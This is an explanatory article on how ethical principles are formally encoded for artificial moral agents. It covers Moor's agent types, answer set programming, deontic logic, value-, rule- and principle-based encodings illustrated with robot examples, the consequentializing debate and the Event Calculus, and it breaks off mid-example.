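# Formal encodings of ethical principles for artificial moral agents: values, rules and principles

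## Artificial moral agents and the logic used to build them

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy whose researchers try to build ethical standards into machines. They hope to build artificial moral agents. An artificial moral agent is a robot or piece of software that uses a representation of ethical criteria to judge or choose actions. An example would be a care robot that consults such criteria before it tells a patient's family that he has stopped taking his medicine. The criteria have to be in a form that the machine can compute with. An encoding is a set of formal statements from which a program can derive ethical verdicts, and researchers have built encodings around values, rules or general principles.

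### Kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor set out a classification that surveys of the field still use. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine is designed to pay out the right amount and an aircraft alarm to sound when the ground is near, though neither contains any statement about honesty or the value of passengers' lives. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the prime example, also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental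 states that are about something).

For engineers, the important distinction is between implicit and explicit agents. Cash machines are implicit agents, so if a bank wants them to treat customers fairly in a new kind of transaction, a programmer has to work out what fairness requires and write new code. An explicit agent would hold the principle itself and apply it to the new case. Artificial moral agents, as defined above, are explicit agents in Moor's sense. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) objected in their survey of the field, *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, that Moor never defines "agent", which leaves it debatable whether an autopilot counts. They preferred the term "ethical machine".

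A person can live by "do no harm" without spelling it out, but a program has only what its programmers wrote and whatever follows from it. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Moor pointed out that a robot applying this law thoroughly might have to roam the world looking for harm to prevent, or interfere with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. Anyone who writes the law formally must decide what counts as harm, how likely it has to be and how far the duty to prevent it extends, and others can then examine and dispute those decisions.

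The argument for a written encoding is mostly about justification, since Moor allowed that a machine might instead acquire its ethics by training a neural network. Humans disagree about ethical verdicts, which makes agreement with humans a poor test of a machine's competence, and Moor thought it would be more credible to ask the machine for its reasons. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, similarly argue that even verified good behaviour does not earn a system justified trust unless the system can also explain its decisions, and that people can read logical rules. However, a rule that forbids harmful actions can be easy to read while all the difficulty lies in how the system decides that an action is harmful.

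This leaves open whether a machine could be morally responsible for what it does. The philosopher Kenneth Himma, whose definitions Tolmeijer and colleagues report, holds that a moral agent must be able to make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do and apply moral rules with understanding, and that these abilities require consciousness. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders distinguish accountability, which requires only that the agent be the source of a morally assessable event, from responsibility, which requires the right intentional states. An engineer can build an explicit agent without choosing between these views. Moor draws a comparison with a chess program, which needs only adequate information and a good way of processing it to play well, not consciousness. When an explicit agent goes wrong, people can treat it as the cause and repair it.

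The two questions overlap at one point, because some ethical theories judge an action partly by what the agent intended. An encoding of such a theory needs something in the machine to serve as the intention, and a goal or a plan in the program can do this. Whether that goal or plan is really an intention is a philosophical question, but the answer doesn't change the verdicts the program derives.

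### The good and the right

Moral philosophers distinguish a theory of the good, which is an account of what makes outcomes good or bad, from a theory of the right, which is an account of which actions are permissible. Two people can agree that five deaths are worse than one and still disagree about whether anyone may kill one person to save five. Designers of artificial moral agents may try to encode either or both kinds of theory.

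Consequentialist ethics derives the right from the good, so the right action is the one with the best consequences. Its best-known form, act utilitarianism, judges each act by its consequences for everyone's overall well-being, while rule utilitarianism applies the same test to the general rules that people might adopt.

In deontological ethics, the morality of an action depends on whether it fits the duties, rules and rights that apply to it. An action can be wrong even if it would produce the best outcome, and the agent's intentions often matter.

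Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate both with a woman on the subway who comes to the aid of an elderly man whom a group of teenagers is harassing. The consequentialist approves because his relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement, and the deontologist because there is a duty to help people in distress. In another of their examples the theories part. John means to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed himself, and so he tells her the truth. Sally arrives sooner, and a follower of Kant will still call what John did wrong. A program that is to reach the first kind of verdict needs a list of outcomes and some way to compare them. For the second it needs a description of the action, including its aim, and a stock of rules. (Virtue ethics, the third large tradition, looks at the character of the agent, and far fewer people have tried to encode it.)

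### Rules, defaults and answer sets

Much of the work on encodings uses logic programming, in which a program consists of statements and the computer derives what follows from them. A basic statement applies a predicate, which names a property or relation, to one or more things. For example, `reveals(tell_daughter, father)` means that telling the daughter reveals something about the father. Names in lower case stand for particular things. A capital letter is a variable that can stand for anything, so `reveals(A, P)` fits any action A that reveals something about any person P.

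Statements combine into rules. Dyoub and colleagues give the general form:

$$H \leftarrow A_1, \ldots, A_m, \text{not } A_{m+1}, \ldots, \text{not } A_n$$

The part left of the arrow is the head, and the part right of it is the body. If $A_1$ to $A_m$ are true, and it is safe to assume that $A_{m+1}$ to $A_n$ are false, then $H$ is true. A rule with an empty body is a fact. A rule with an empty head is a constraint, which rules out any set of conclusions in which its whole body is true.

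Here "not" means negation as failure, where the program treats a statement as false when it cannot derive it. People reason the same way with a railway timetable. It lists only the trains that run, so a traveller who finds no train at four o'clock concludes that there isn't one.

Suppose a care robot has watched over an old man during the night, and his daughter calls to ask how he slept. Four lines of code are enough to produce a very crude verdict. The sign `:-` is the typed form of the arrow and can be read as "if".

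```
action(tell_daughter).
reveals(tell_daughter, father).
forbidden(A) :- reveals(A, P), objects(P).
permitted(A) :- action(A), not forbidden(A).
```

The first two lines are facts. The third forbids an action if it reveals something about a person who objects. To forbid telling the daughter, the program would have to derive `objects(father)`, but no line supplies it. Because the program can't derive `forbidden(tell_daughter)`, `not forbidden(tell_daughter)` succeeds in the fourth line. `action(tell_daughter)` is also true, so the program derives `permitted(tell_daughter)`, which means the robot may answer.

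Now the father lets it be known that he wants his nights kept private, and somebody adds one fact:

```
objects(father).
```

The third line now yields `forbidden(tell_daughter)`, so the "not" condition in the fourth line fails and the permission no longer follows. All four original lines are unchanged.

This cannot happen in classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Reasoning in which new information can remove an old conclusion is non-monotonic. Ethical judgement seems to need it because, as Dyoub and colleagues put it, ethical rules are default rules, which tolerate exceptions. For example, one may pass on news of a relative unless he objects or the caller is lying about who she is, and more exceptions can always be added. A classical version of the fourth line would permit the action only if the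 robot could prove that no exception applied, which it could hardly ever do. The alternative is to write every exception into the rule, which Tolmeijer and colleagues expect would make it extremely long.

The argument is convincing for agents with incomplete information, and that includes every agent anyone will build. It proves less about ethics itself. There may be a complete and exceptionless rule about confidences that nobody has managed to write down, in which case defaults are only a stopgap. Particularists hold instead that all moral rules are rules of thumb. A programmer can use defaults without deciding between these views.

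Defaults do carry a risk. The four-line program permits the robot to speak when the father has no objection, and equally when he objects and nobody has told the robot. If that is the wrong way to err, the programmer can turn the default round. Answer set programming, the form of logic programming described below, has a second, stronger negation, usually typed as a minus sign, which requires a positive reason to believe that something is false. Replacing the third line with

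```
forbidden(A) :- reveals(A, P), not -objects(P).
```

forbids the disclosure unless the program can derive that the father does not object. The two versions differ only in what they do about silence, and choosing between them is an ethical decision even though it looks like a technical one.

Running a program from top to bottom works for small cases. Answer set programming has a more general method, in which a solver searches for answer sets, which are sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules at once. To test a candidate set, we first replace the variables with names in every possible way. We then delete each rule that contains "not x" for some x in the candidate, and remove the "not" parts from the other rules, since the candidate already agrees with them. If the conclusions that follow from the remaining rules are exactly the candidate, and it breaks no constraint, the candidate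 is an answer set.

For the original four lines, one candidate contains the two facts and `forbidden(tell_daughter)`. Including the prohibition removes the permission rule, and the remaining lines yield only the two facts. The candidate fails because those lines do not derive the prohibition. If the candidate contains `permitted(tell_daughter)` instead, the lines derive exactly what it contains, so it passes.

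That program has a single answer set. Others have several, as when a robot can reach only one of two patients:

```
help(ann) :- not help(ben).
help(ben) :- not help(ann).
```

In one answer set the robot helps Ann and in the other it helps Ben. Adding the constraint `:- help(ben).` leaves only the first. Each answer set can represent a possible course of action, and constraints can rule out the unacceptable ones. A program can also have no answer set, usually because its rules contradict one another.

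### Obligation, permission and prohibition

In the program above, `forbidden` and `permitted` are just names. The solver would behave identically if they were `blue` and `green`. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, builds the meaning in. It adds operators that apply to a whole statement $p$: $O\,p$ for "it is obligatory that $p$", $P\,p$ for "it is permitted that $p$" and $F\,p$ for "it is forbidden that $p$". With $\neg$ for "not" in its classical sense, obligation is enough to define the other two:

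$$F\,p = O\,\neg p \qquad\qquad P\,p = \neg O\,\neg p$$

To forbid something is to require its absence, and to permit it is not to require its absence. The usual interpretation is that $O\,p$ is true when $p$ holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible world in which people satisfy all the norms. Standard deontic logic also assumes that whatever is obligatory is permitted, so that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. It deliberately does not assume that whatever is obligatory happens. $O\,p$ and $\neg p$ can both be true, and together they describe a violation. (The standard system also has some notorious paradoxes, several of them about what someone ought to do after breaking a duty.)

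A programmer who works with answer sets has to supply these connections by hand. If the rules make the same action obligatory and forbidden, the solver will return both verdicts without reporting an error. The constraint `:- obligatory(A), forbidden(A).` prevents that, but a program with one such conflict then has no answer set, and so no verdict on any other action either. The fourth line of the care robot's program permits any action that the program cannot prove to be forbidden. This matches the deontic definition of permission only if the program contains every prohibition that applies and every fact that would trigger one.

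### From the 2000s to the present

Researchers began to build such systems in the mid-2000s. In 2005 Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach distinguished between top-down systems, which start from an ethical theory, bottom-up systems, which learn from examples, and hybrids of the two. The field still uses this distinction. In the same year Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented two programs: Jeremy, which recommends the action with the greatest net pleasure, and W.D., which weighs several duties against each other. Dyoub and colleagues describe another early project, which compared candidate ethical codes for two hospital robots using deontic logic and an interactive theorem prover, a program that builds proofs together with a human user. Under the harshest code, the robots would end one patient's life support to obtain organs for five people and delay another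 patient's costly pain medication. Under the most benevolent, they would do neither. The designers wanted the robots to stop and ask people for guidance whenever their automated reasoning failed. In 2007 Jean-Gabriel Ganascia used answer set programming to formalise ideas from Aristotle, Kant and Kant's critic Benjamin Constant. A decade later Fiona Berreby and her colleagues combined answer set programming with the Event Calculus, a logic of events and their effects over time, to encode a range of ethical principles.

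In a 2020 survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases for machines that had been built or described in enough detail to build, and found 49 papers describing 48 of them. Nearly all the consequentialist machines used act utilitarianism. Two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted the papers by ethical theory but could not agree on four of them after several rounds, which suggests that others may not recognise a theory even when it is written in code.

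The broadest recent survey is *Computational Machine Ethics* by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025). Among the papers they cover, about 70% of those that start from rules or consequences work top-down, and about 80% of those that start from datasets or examples work bottom-up. They consider logic-based systems transparent, but note that people still have to encode all the relevant information by hand and that few systems have been used in realistic settings. Researchers have been turning towards learning. Vishwanath (2024) screened 808 candidate papers for a review of machine ethics that uses reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards.

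The older concerns persist in reinforcement learning. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that rewards attach numbers to outcomes, and so tend to make the agent a consequentialist whether or not its designers intended that. The paper proposes combining a learning agent with explicit reasoning about moral reasons, following a formal account by the philosopher John Horty. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark of moral alignment for agents that make sequences of decisions, still cites logic-programming papers on machine ethics.

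## How value-based, rule-based and principle-based encodings differ

Value-based, rule-based and principle-based encodings can all produce the same verdict, such as `permitted(a)` or `forbidden(a)`. They differ in which statements express the moral content and in how the program derives the verdict from them.

A value-based encoding states what makes events or states of the world good or bad, and the program judges the available actions by comparing their outcomes. A rule-based encoding states which kinds of action are obligatory, permitted or forbidden under which conditions, so the program only has to recognise the kind of action and check the conditions. A principle-based encoding states a general test that names no particular action and can be applied to any action based on its causes, effects, aims or reasons. The program needs a description of the action in those terms.

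### A robot at the window

Suppose a delivery robot arrives at a locked house and sees through the window that the tenant has collapsed. It has no signal to call for help. It could break the window to reach her, or drive on to its next delivery. All three encodings can share a description of the situation, and the default from the care robot's program that permits whatever the program cannot prove to be forbidden:

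```
emergency.
action(break_window).                  action(drive_on).
leads_to(break_window, broken_glass).  leads_to(drive_on, no_treatment).
harms(break_window, landlord).         harms(drive_on, tenant).
aim(break_window, rescue).             aim(drive_on, delivery).
permitted(A) :- action(A), not forbidden(A).
```

A value-based encoding adds two lines:

```
worse(no_treatment, broken_glass).
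forbidden(A) :- leads_to(A, X), leads_to(B, Y), worse(X, Y).
```

The `worse` line is a very small theory of the good. The other line forbids an action if some alternative has a better result, so the program forbids driving on and permits breaking the window. Without that second line, the program would still rank an untreated person as worse than broken glass, but it would permit both actions by default. Values therefore give no verdict without a principle such as "choose the best", and that principle can't be applied until someone specifies what is better than what.

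A rule-based encoding could be:

```
forbidden(break_window) :- not emergency.
forbidden(drive_on) :- emergency.
```

This encoding makes no comparisons. The robot must not break windows except in an emergency, and it must not drive on during one.

For a principle-based encoding, one line is enough:

```
forbidden(A) :- harms(A, P), not aim(A, rescue).
```

This principle forbids any action that harms somebody unless its aim is to rescue someone. It is crude because it would let the robot wreck a house to reach a man with a sprained ankle. It also relies on a description that counts driving on as harming the tenant, though some moral philosophers would say the robot merely fails to help her. Still, it gives the same two verdicts as the others.

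### Forcing the lock

Now the engineers fit the robot with a tool that can force the front door. Every encoding needs a description of the new action:

```
action(force_lock).
leads_to(force_lock, broken_lock).
harms(force_lock, landlord).
aim(force_lock, rescue).
```

The moral statements that each encoding must gain are different (the percent sign marks a comment):

```
% value-based
worse(no_treatment, broken_lock).
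worse(broken_glass, broken_lock).

% rule-based
forbidden(force_lock) :- not emergency.

% principle-based: nothing to add
```

In the value-based encoding, somebody has to rank a broken lock against the outcomes already ranked. If the outcomes had numerical values, adding one for the broken lock would be enough. Once broken glass is ranked as worse than a broken lock, the program forbids breaking the window, even though nobody has changed a statement about that action. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) distinguishes ethical theories that judge an action relative to its alternatives from those that judge each action independently. The value-based encoding here is relative, so adding a tool can make a previously permitted action wrong.

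The rule-based encoding judges each action independently, so it still permits the window. Its weakness is that a programmer may forget the new rule. Testing the rescue would not reveal the mistake, because forcing the lock should be permitted in an emergency anyway. But on an ordinary delivery when nobody answers the door, the robot would also be permitted to force the lock and leave a parcel in the hall.

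With the principle-based encoding, the robot may force the lock to rescue the tenant but not to deliver a parcel. The encoding needs the line `harms(force_lock, landlord)` instead of a rule against forcing locks, and leaving out that line has the same effect as forgetting the rule. The principle also gives no reason to choose between the window and the lock, because it has no way of counting one harm as smaller than another.

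The comparison somewhat understates how well rules extend to new actions, because these two rules mention actions by name. Berreby and colleagues criticise an earlier program on similar grounds. It forbids intentional killing, but it needs a separate statement for each action that counts as one, so each new scenario needs a new program. Their own version of "do not kill" forbids any action that has a killing among its consequences, and the program works out which actions those are. This is still a rule, but it extends to new actions as easily as a principle does. The difference between rules and principles is therefore partly one of degree.

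### Unsettled terms

Researchers use these words in conflicting ways. In *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier give a single definition for "principle or moral value", which covers policies and ways of acting. Their example, "Thou shalt not lie", is a rule by the definitions above.

In biomedical ethics, a principle is a mid-level duty that other duties can outweigh. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) describes MedEthEx, a medical advice program with three such principles: protect the patient's autonomy, avoid harming the patient and promote the patient's welfare. If a patient refuses a treatment that would help her, autonomy and welfare conflict, and neither principle determines what to do. The program learns from earlier cases which duty should take priority. Because the program weighs these principles against each other,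 they work more like values than like tests.

Bonnet (2016), in *Architectures for Ethical Autonomous Agents*, places rules under morals, which evaluate good and evil, and principles and maxims under ethics, which evaluates right and wrong. His maxims include "minimize suffering". In Kant's ethics, a maxim is an agent's own policy of doing an action for a purpose, and that policy may be bad. Because the labels are unreliable, anyone comparing two systems has to look at what the statements in each one do.

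### Two architectures that keep the kinds apart

Berreby and colleagues divide ethical assessment among four models. The first two, which contain no ethics, use the Event Calculus to determine what happens and what causes what, in terms of events and fluents (facts whose truth can change over time).

| Model | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The actions performed, the initial facts and a specification of events | An event trace: which events occur and which fluents hold at each time |
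| Causal | The event trace and the specification of events | A causal trace: which events and fluents brought about which others |
| The good | Values or rights, an ethical specification of events and a theory of the good | An assessment of events as good or bad |
| The right | The causal trace, plus the assessment of events or a set of deontological specifications where the theory needs them | A verdict on each action under each theory of the right |

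If we write the four models as $\mathcal{A}$, $\mathcal{C}$, $\mathcal{G}$ and $\mathcal{R}$, an action $\alpha$ is permissible when they jointly entail that it is:

$$\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{R} \models \text{permissible}(\alpha)$$

For the delivery robot, the program would separately simulate breaking the window and driving on. The causal model would link the blow to the broken glass, the broken glass to the robot getting in, and the robot getting in to the tenant getting help. It would derive these links, which were simply asserted in the `leads_to` lines above. The model of the good would mark the help as good and the damage as bad, and the model of the right would apply its tests.

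Here, value-based content belongs in the model of the good, and rules and principles belong in the model of the right. Consequentialist theories need a model of the good, as do deontological theories that also weigh consequences, but a purely deontological theory, such as a code of conduct, does not.

The separation lets a programmer replace one model and keep the others fixed. In Berreby and colleagues' test case, a doctor chooses between three experimental treatments, each of which cures some patients and kills others. With helpfulness as the value, act utilitarianism permits only the treatment that cures the most people. When they replaced helpfulness with a right to life but kept act utilitarianism, the program permitted only the treatment that kills the fewest. The architecture does not derive the agent's aim, so a programmer still enters it by hand, and they acknowledge that they handle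 intention only implicitly.

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, draw the line in a different place. Their agent turns its view of the world into beliefs and desires, then works out which actions it could perform and which would satisfy a desire. After that it applies a theory of the good, which has two parts:

- A value support $\langle\langle a, w\rangle, v\rangle$ records that doing action $a$ in situation $w$ promotes the value $v$. For example, giving to someone whom the agent believes to be poor promotes generosity.
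- A moral rule $\langle w, o, m\rangle$ attaches a moral valuation $m$ to an action or value $o$ in situation $w$. For example, killing a human is immoral, and being honest with a liar is "quite good".

A moral rule in this model evaluates an action but doesn't forbid it. The theory of the right determines whether the action is forbidden, using ethical principles and an order of preference among them. Each principle is a function that returns true or false for an action, given the agent's abilities, desires and moral evaluations. In an example from Cointe and colleagues, a starving orphan's theft of an apple is immoral, but some philosophers still consider it acceptable.

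A case from Benjamin Constant's dispute with Kant illustrates the model. A man is hiding in the agent's house from a killer, who asks where he is and threatens the agent. The agent has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and it wants to avoid trouble. It can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. Under principle P1, the agent should do any possible action that a moral rule or a desire supports. Under P2, it should avoid any action that a moral rule forbids. P3 is the doctrine of double effect, which allows some harms as side effects of a good action but not as the means to it.

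| Action | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | passes | fails | passes |
| Lie | passes | fails | fails |
| Refuse to answer | passes | passes | passes |

The agent ranks P3 above P2 and P2 above P1, and breaks ties by going down the list. It therefore refuses to answer, though refusing would win under any order because it passes every test. The example also takes the entries in the table as given. Telling the truth supposedly passes the doctrine of double effect, but the doctrine requires a proportionately serious reason for allowing the harm, and it is hard to see how avoiding trouble could justify giving a man up to be murdered. Bonnemains and colleagues objected more generally that the model does not specify how an agent determines that an action is right or moral, and that it has no account of causation.

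The order of principles matters more in their program about Robin Hood, who can give, steal, court Marian or wait. No action satisfies his top-ranked principle, which requires an action to be possible, desired and moral. Only giving to Paul, who is poor, satisfies the second, so the program recommends it. Stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian all satisfy the third. Swapping the second and third principles would make the program recommend those actions instead, even with the same values, moral rules and facts.

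Robin can also judge other agents. When Little John gives to Peter, Robin judges this unethical because he believes Peter isn't poor. After the programmers replace Robin's beliefs with Little John's, in which Peter is poor and Paul is rich, Robin judges the gift ethical. Cointe and colleagues argue that agents need explicit representations like this to understand each other's ethics. Implicit agents contain no statement of their ethics, so nobody can measure how far the ethics of two such agents differ.

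### Does the distinction collapse?

A sceptic could reply that all of this is a difference of notation:

1. A robot's program can represent only finitely many situations and actions.
2. An encoding of any kind gives one verdict on each action in each situation.
3. A programmer can copy these verdicts into a table of rules, with one line for each action in each situation.
4. A programmer can also turn them into a ranking of outcomes, by placing the outcome of every permitted action above the outcome of every forbidden alternative, and then add the principle "choose an action whose outcome no alternative outranks".
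5. Encodings that give the same verdicts are the same encoding in different notation.

If all five premises are true, the choice between values, rules and principles is only a matter of convenience.

Moral philosophers call the fourth step consequentializing. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, described the method, which builds whatever features of an action a theory considers relevant into the action's consequences. If the theory says not to break promises, then "a promise has been broken" becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, that consequence outweighs any amount of anything else. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argued that the method works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory. Some philosophers also accept something like the fifth premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* compares their view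 to the relation between Celsius and Fahrenheit, two ways of stating the same temperature.

The translation also works in the other direction. One can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by assuming that an action respects humanity if and only if it maximises the balance of pleasure over pain.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, replied that some theories resist the ranking step. He takes consequentialism to be the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, the same for everybody, and that the right actions are always those whose worlds come top among the alternatives. Let $R_i(A)$ be the set of right alternatives for agent $i$ facing the finite set of alternatives $A$. Brown proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

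- Agent neutrality: $R_i(A) = R_j(A)$ for any agents $i$ and $j$.
- No moral dilemmas: $R_i(A)$ is never empty.
- Dominance: if $x$ and $y$ are both available in $A$ and in $B$, and $x$ is right and $y$ wrong in $A$, then $y$ is also wrong in $B$.

A theory that requires each person to avoid violating rights, even to prevent more violations by others, is not agent-neutral. Suppose that in one world you violate a right and I don't, and in another I do and you don't. Under this theory, I should choose the first world and you should choose the second, so we can't both use the same ranking of worlds.

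Absolute prohibitions can violate the second condition. If a programmer removes the emergency exception from the delivery robot's rules and writes `forbidden(break_window).` as a plain fact, the original rule-based encoding forbids both breaking the window and driving on. No ranking can reproduce this, because any finite set of ranked outcomes has at least one that no other outranks.

Brown's example for dominance is a theory that counts an option as right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being of the best option available, and wrong otherwise. If the options offer 100, 80 and 120 units, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If the option worth 120 is replaced by one worth 60, the threshold falls to 80, and the option worth 80 becomes right even though the option worth 100 is still available.

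Howard disputes these limits in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, arguing against Brown and others that a consequentialist theory can keep agent-neutral value and still include constraints on what each agent may do. Brown also acknowledges that restricting which choices count as possible might rescue some translations. A programmer could write the agent's name and the full list of alternatives into the description of each outcome. No outcome would then appear in two different choices, so neither agent neutrality nor dominance could fail, though dilemmas still could not be translated. But the ranking would then be in effect a table of verdicts, and Brown's conditions never applied to tables, which can record any pattern of verdicts.

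The fifth premise is the weaker one. Theories with the same verdicts can give different reasons, and reasons are much of what people want from a machine with written ethics. When the landlord asks why the robot broke his window, the principle-based program can give the rescue as its reason, while the table contains only the line for that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even philosophers who consequentialize for practical purposes, such as applying decision theory when information is incomplete, can grant that the translation obscures the original explanation.

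Engineers also object that encodings that give the same verdicts on known cases can behave differently on new ones. The robot's three encodings agreed about breaking the window and driving on. Once the robot could force the lock, the value-based encoding ruled out breaking the window, while the other two permitted it. Without its new line, the rule-based encoding also permitted forced entry on ordinary deliveries. A table copied from the original verdicts would have had no line for the lock.

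Consequentializers can correctly answer that they require the same verdicts in every possible case, including new ones. Two programs that were equivalent over every case would behave identically until someone edited them. But a table covering every case is very hard to produce. With twenty yes-or-no facts and three actions, it needs more than three million lines, and somebody must know the verdict for each line before writing it. The obvious way to find the verdicts is to run the encoding that the table was supposed to replace. The ranking in the fourth premise has the same problem, because constructing it requires the verdicts.

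The encodings also differ in how people edit them. To make the robot prefer breaking the lock to breaking the window, a programmer using the value-based encoding adds `worse(broken_glass, broken_lock)`. A programmer using the table has to find every situation in which both are possible and change the verdict on breaking the window in each.

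## Actions, change and causation in the Event Calculus

The delivery robot's program contained facts such as `leads_to(break_window, broken_glass)`, which a programmer had asserted. To derive them, a program needs an account of how events change the world. One such account is the Event Calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, mainly for updating databases and understanding narratives. If a personnel database records that a company hired Mary in May and that she left in October, a program should be able to infer that she was an employee in July, although nobody entered a fact about July.

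The program gets there by way of events and fluents. Hiring Mary is an event, and her being an employee is a fluent. An event initiates a fluent if it makes the fluent true and terminates it if it makes the fluent false. In between, the fluent persists. In a simplified form that later became standard, the central axiom is:

$$\text{HoldsAt}(f,t_2) \leftarrow \text{Happens}(e,t_1),\ \text{Initiates}(e,f,t_1),\ t_1<t_2,\ \text{not Clipped}(t_1,f,t_2)$$

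A fluent $f$ holds at $t_2$ if an earlier event initiated it and nothing has clipped it since, which means that no event terminated it between $t_1$ and $t_2$. The "not" is negation as failure, so the program assumes that a fluent persists unless it can derive that something ended it. Without this default, a programmer would have to list everything that each event leaves unchanged. Hiring Mary doesn't repaint the office or alter anybody else's salary, and so on without end. (Logicians call this the frame problem.)

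### The 2017 axioms

The version that Berreby and colleagues built in 2017 advances in numbered steps, and an event at one step has its effects at the next. Four axioms determine which fluents hold. Leaving out the conditions that only list the available steps and simulations, they amount to:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{holds}(S,F,0) &\leftarrow \text{initially}(F)\\
\text{holds}(S,F,T{+}1) &\leftarrow \text{occurs}(S,E,T),\ \text{effect}(E,F)\\
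\text{holds}(S,F,T{+}1) &\leftarrow \text{holds}(S,F,T),\ \text{not clipped}(S,F,T),\ \text{not nonInertial}(F)\\
\text{clipped}(S,F,T) &\leftarrow \text{occurs}(S,E,T),\ \text{effect}(E,\text{neg}(F))
\end{aligned}$$

In a simulation $S$, a fluent $F$ holds at time $T = 0$ if the programmer specifies that it does. It holds at a later time if an event $E$ at the previous step had it as an effect. A fluent that held at the previous step also continues to hold unless an event clipped it or it is one of the special fluents that last only one step. An event clips a fluent if it has the fluent's negation, $\text{neg}(F)$, as an effect.

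Four more axioms determine which events occur:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{incomplete}(S,E,T) &\leftarrow \text{prec}(F,E),\ \text{not holds}(S,F,T)\\
\text{possible}(S,E,T) &\leftarrow \text{not incomplete}(S,E,T)\\
\text{occurs}(S,A,T) &\leftarrow \text{act}(A),\ \text{possible}(S,A,T),\ \text{performs}(S,D,A,T)\\
\text{occurs}(S,U,T) &\leftarrow \text{auto}(U),\ \text{possible}(S,U,T)
\end{aligned}$$

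An event is possible if all its preconditions hold, and incomplete otherwise. An action $A$ occurs if it is possible and an agent $D$ performs it. An automatic event $U$ needs no agent and occurs as soon as it is possible.

Berreby and colleagues added automatic events to the standard calculus. These matter a good deal for ethics because they allow an action to have remote effects that the programmer hasn't written into the action itself. They also added fluents that last for one step, which suit passing conditions, and the index $S$, which lets the program run several courses of action side by side. The initial facts have no such index, so all simulations start from the same situation and differ only in what the agents do.

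The axioms let several events occur at once but have no way to settle conflicts between them. If one event initiates a fluent at the same step that another terminates it, the fluent holds, because the effect axiom requires only the initiating event. *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a longer French version of the framework by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, adds priorities between events. When two incompatible events are possible at the same time, only the one with priority occurs.

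### A drug and an allergy

Suppose a care robot gives a drug to a patient who is allergic to it:

```
act(give).               auto(reaction).
effect(give, active).    effect(reaction, ill).
prec(active, reaction).  prec(allergic, reaction).
nonInertial(active).     initially(allergic).
performs(sim1, robot, give, 0).
```

The drug wears off after one step, so `active` is non-inertial. The trace for `sim1` can be worked out by hand.

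At time 0, only `allergic` holds. The robot performs `give`, which has no preconditions, so it occurs. The reaction can't occur yet because the drug is not active.

At time 1, `active` holds as an effect of `give`, and `allergic` still holds. Both preconditions of the reaction are met, so it occurs without anyone choosing it.

At time 2, `ill` holds as an effect of the reaction. The drug is no longer active, because `active` does not persist and nobody gave another dose at time 1. The patient is still allergic. Nothing further happens, and he is still ill at time 3. He stays ill for as long as the simulation runs, because no event in the program terminates `ill`. For patients to recover, the programmer would have to add an event that does.

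To repeat the run without the allergy, we have to delete `initially(allergic)` and run the program again, because a second simulation in the same program would share the initial facts.

| Time | Holds (allergic) | Occurs (allergic) | Holds (not allergic) | Occurs (not allergic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | allergic | give | nothing | give |
| 1 | allergic, active | reaction | active | nothing |
| 2 | allergic, ill | nothing | nothing | nothing |
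| 3 | allergic, ill | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The robot does the same thing in both runs, and the program contains no statement that giving the drug makes people ill. If a second simulation, `sim2`, contains no `performs` fact, the robot withholds the drug there, and the program can compare the outcomes of giving and withholding it for this allergic patient.

The one-step fluents are needed because, without `nonInertial(active)`, the drug stays active forever and the reaction occurs at every step from time 1 onward.

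### From the trace to consequences

The trace records what happened and when, but not what brought about what. Berreby and colleagues add a definition of consequence for that purpose. A fluent is a consequence of an event if the event initiates it and both obtain. An event is a consequence of a fluent if the fluent is a precondition of the event and, again, both obtain. The program applies the definition with three rules, in which $E_1$ and $E_3$ are events and $C$ may be an event or a fluent:

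$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cons}(S,E,T,F) &\leftarrow \text{occurs}(S,E,T),\ \text{effect}(E,F),\ \text{holds}(S,F,T{+}1)\\
\text{cons}(S,F,T,E) &\leftarrow \text{occurs}(S,E,T),\ \text{prec}(F,E),\ \text{holds}(S,F,T)\\
\text{cons}(S,E_1,T_1,E_3) &\leftarrow \text{cons}(S,E_1,T_1,C),\ \text{cons}(S,C,T_2,E_3),\ T_2>T_1
\end{aligned}$$

For the allergic patient, the first rule links `give` at time 0 to `active`, and the reaction at time 1 to `ill`. The second links `active` and `allergic`, both at time 1, to the reaction. The third joins two of these links, so the program derives that the reaction is a consequence of giving the drug:

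```
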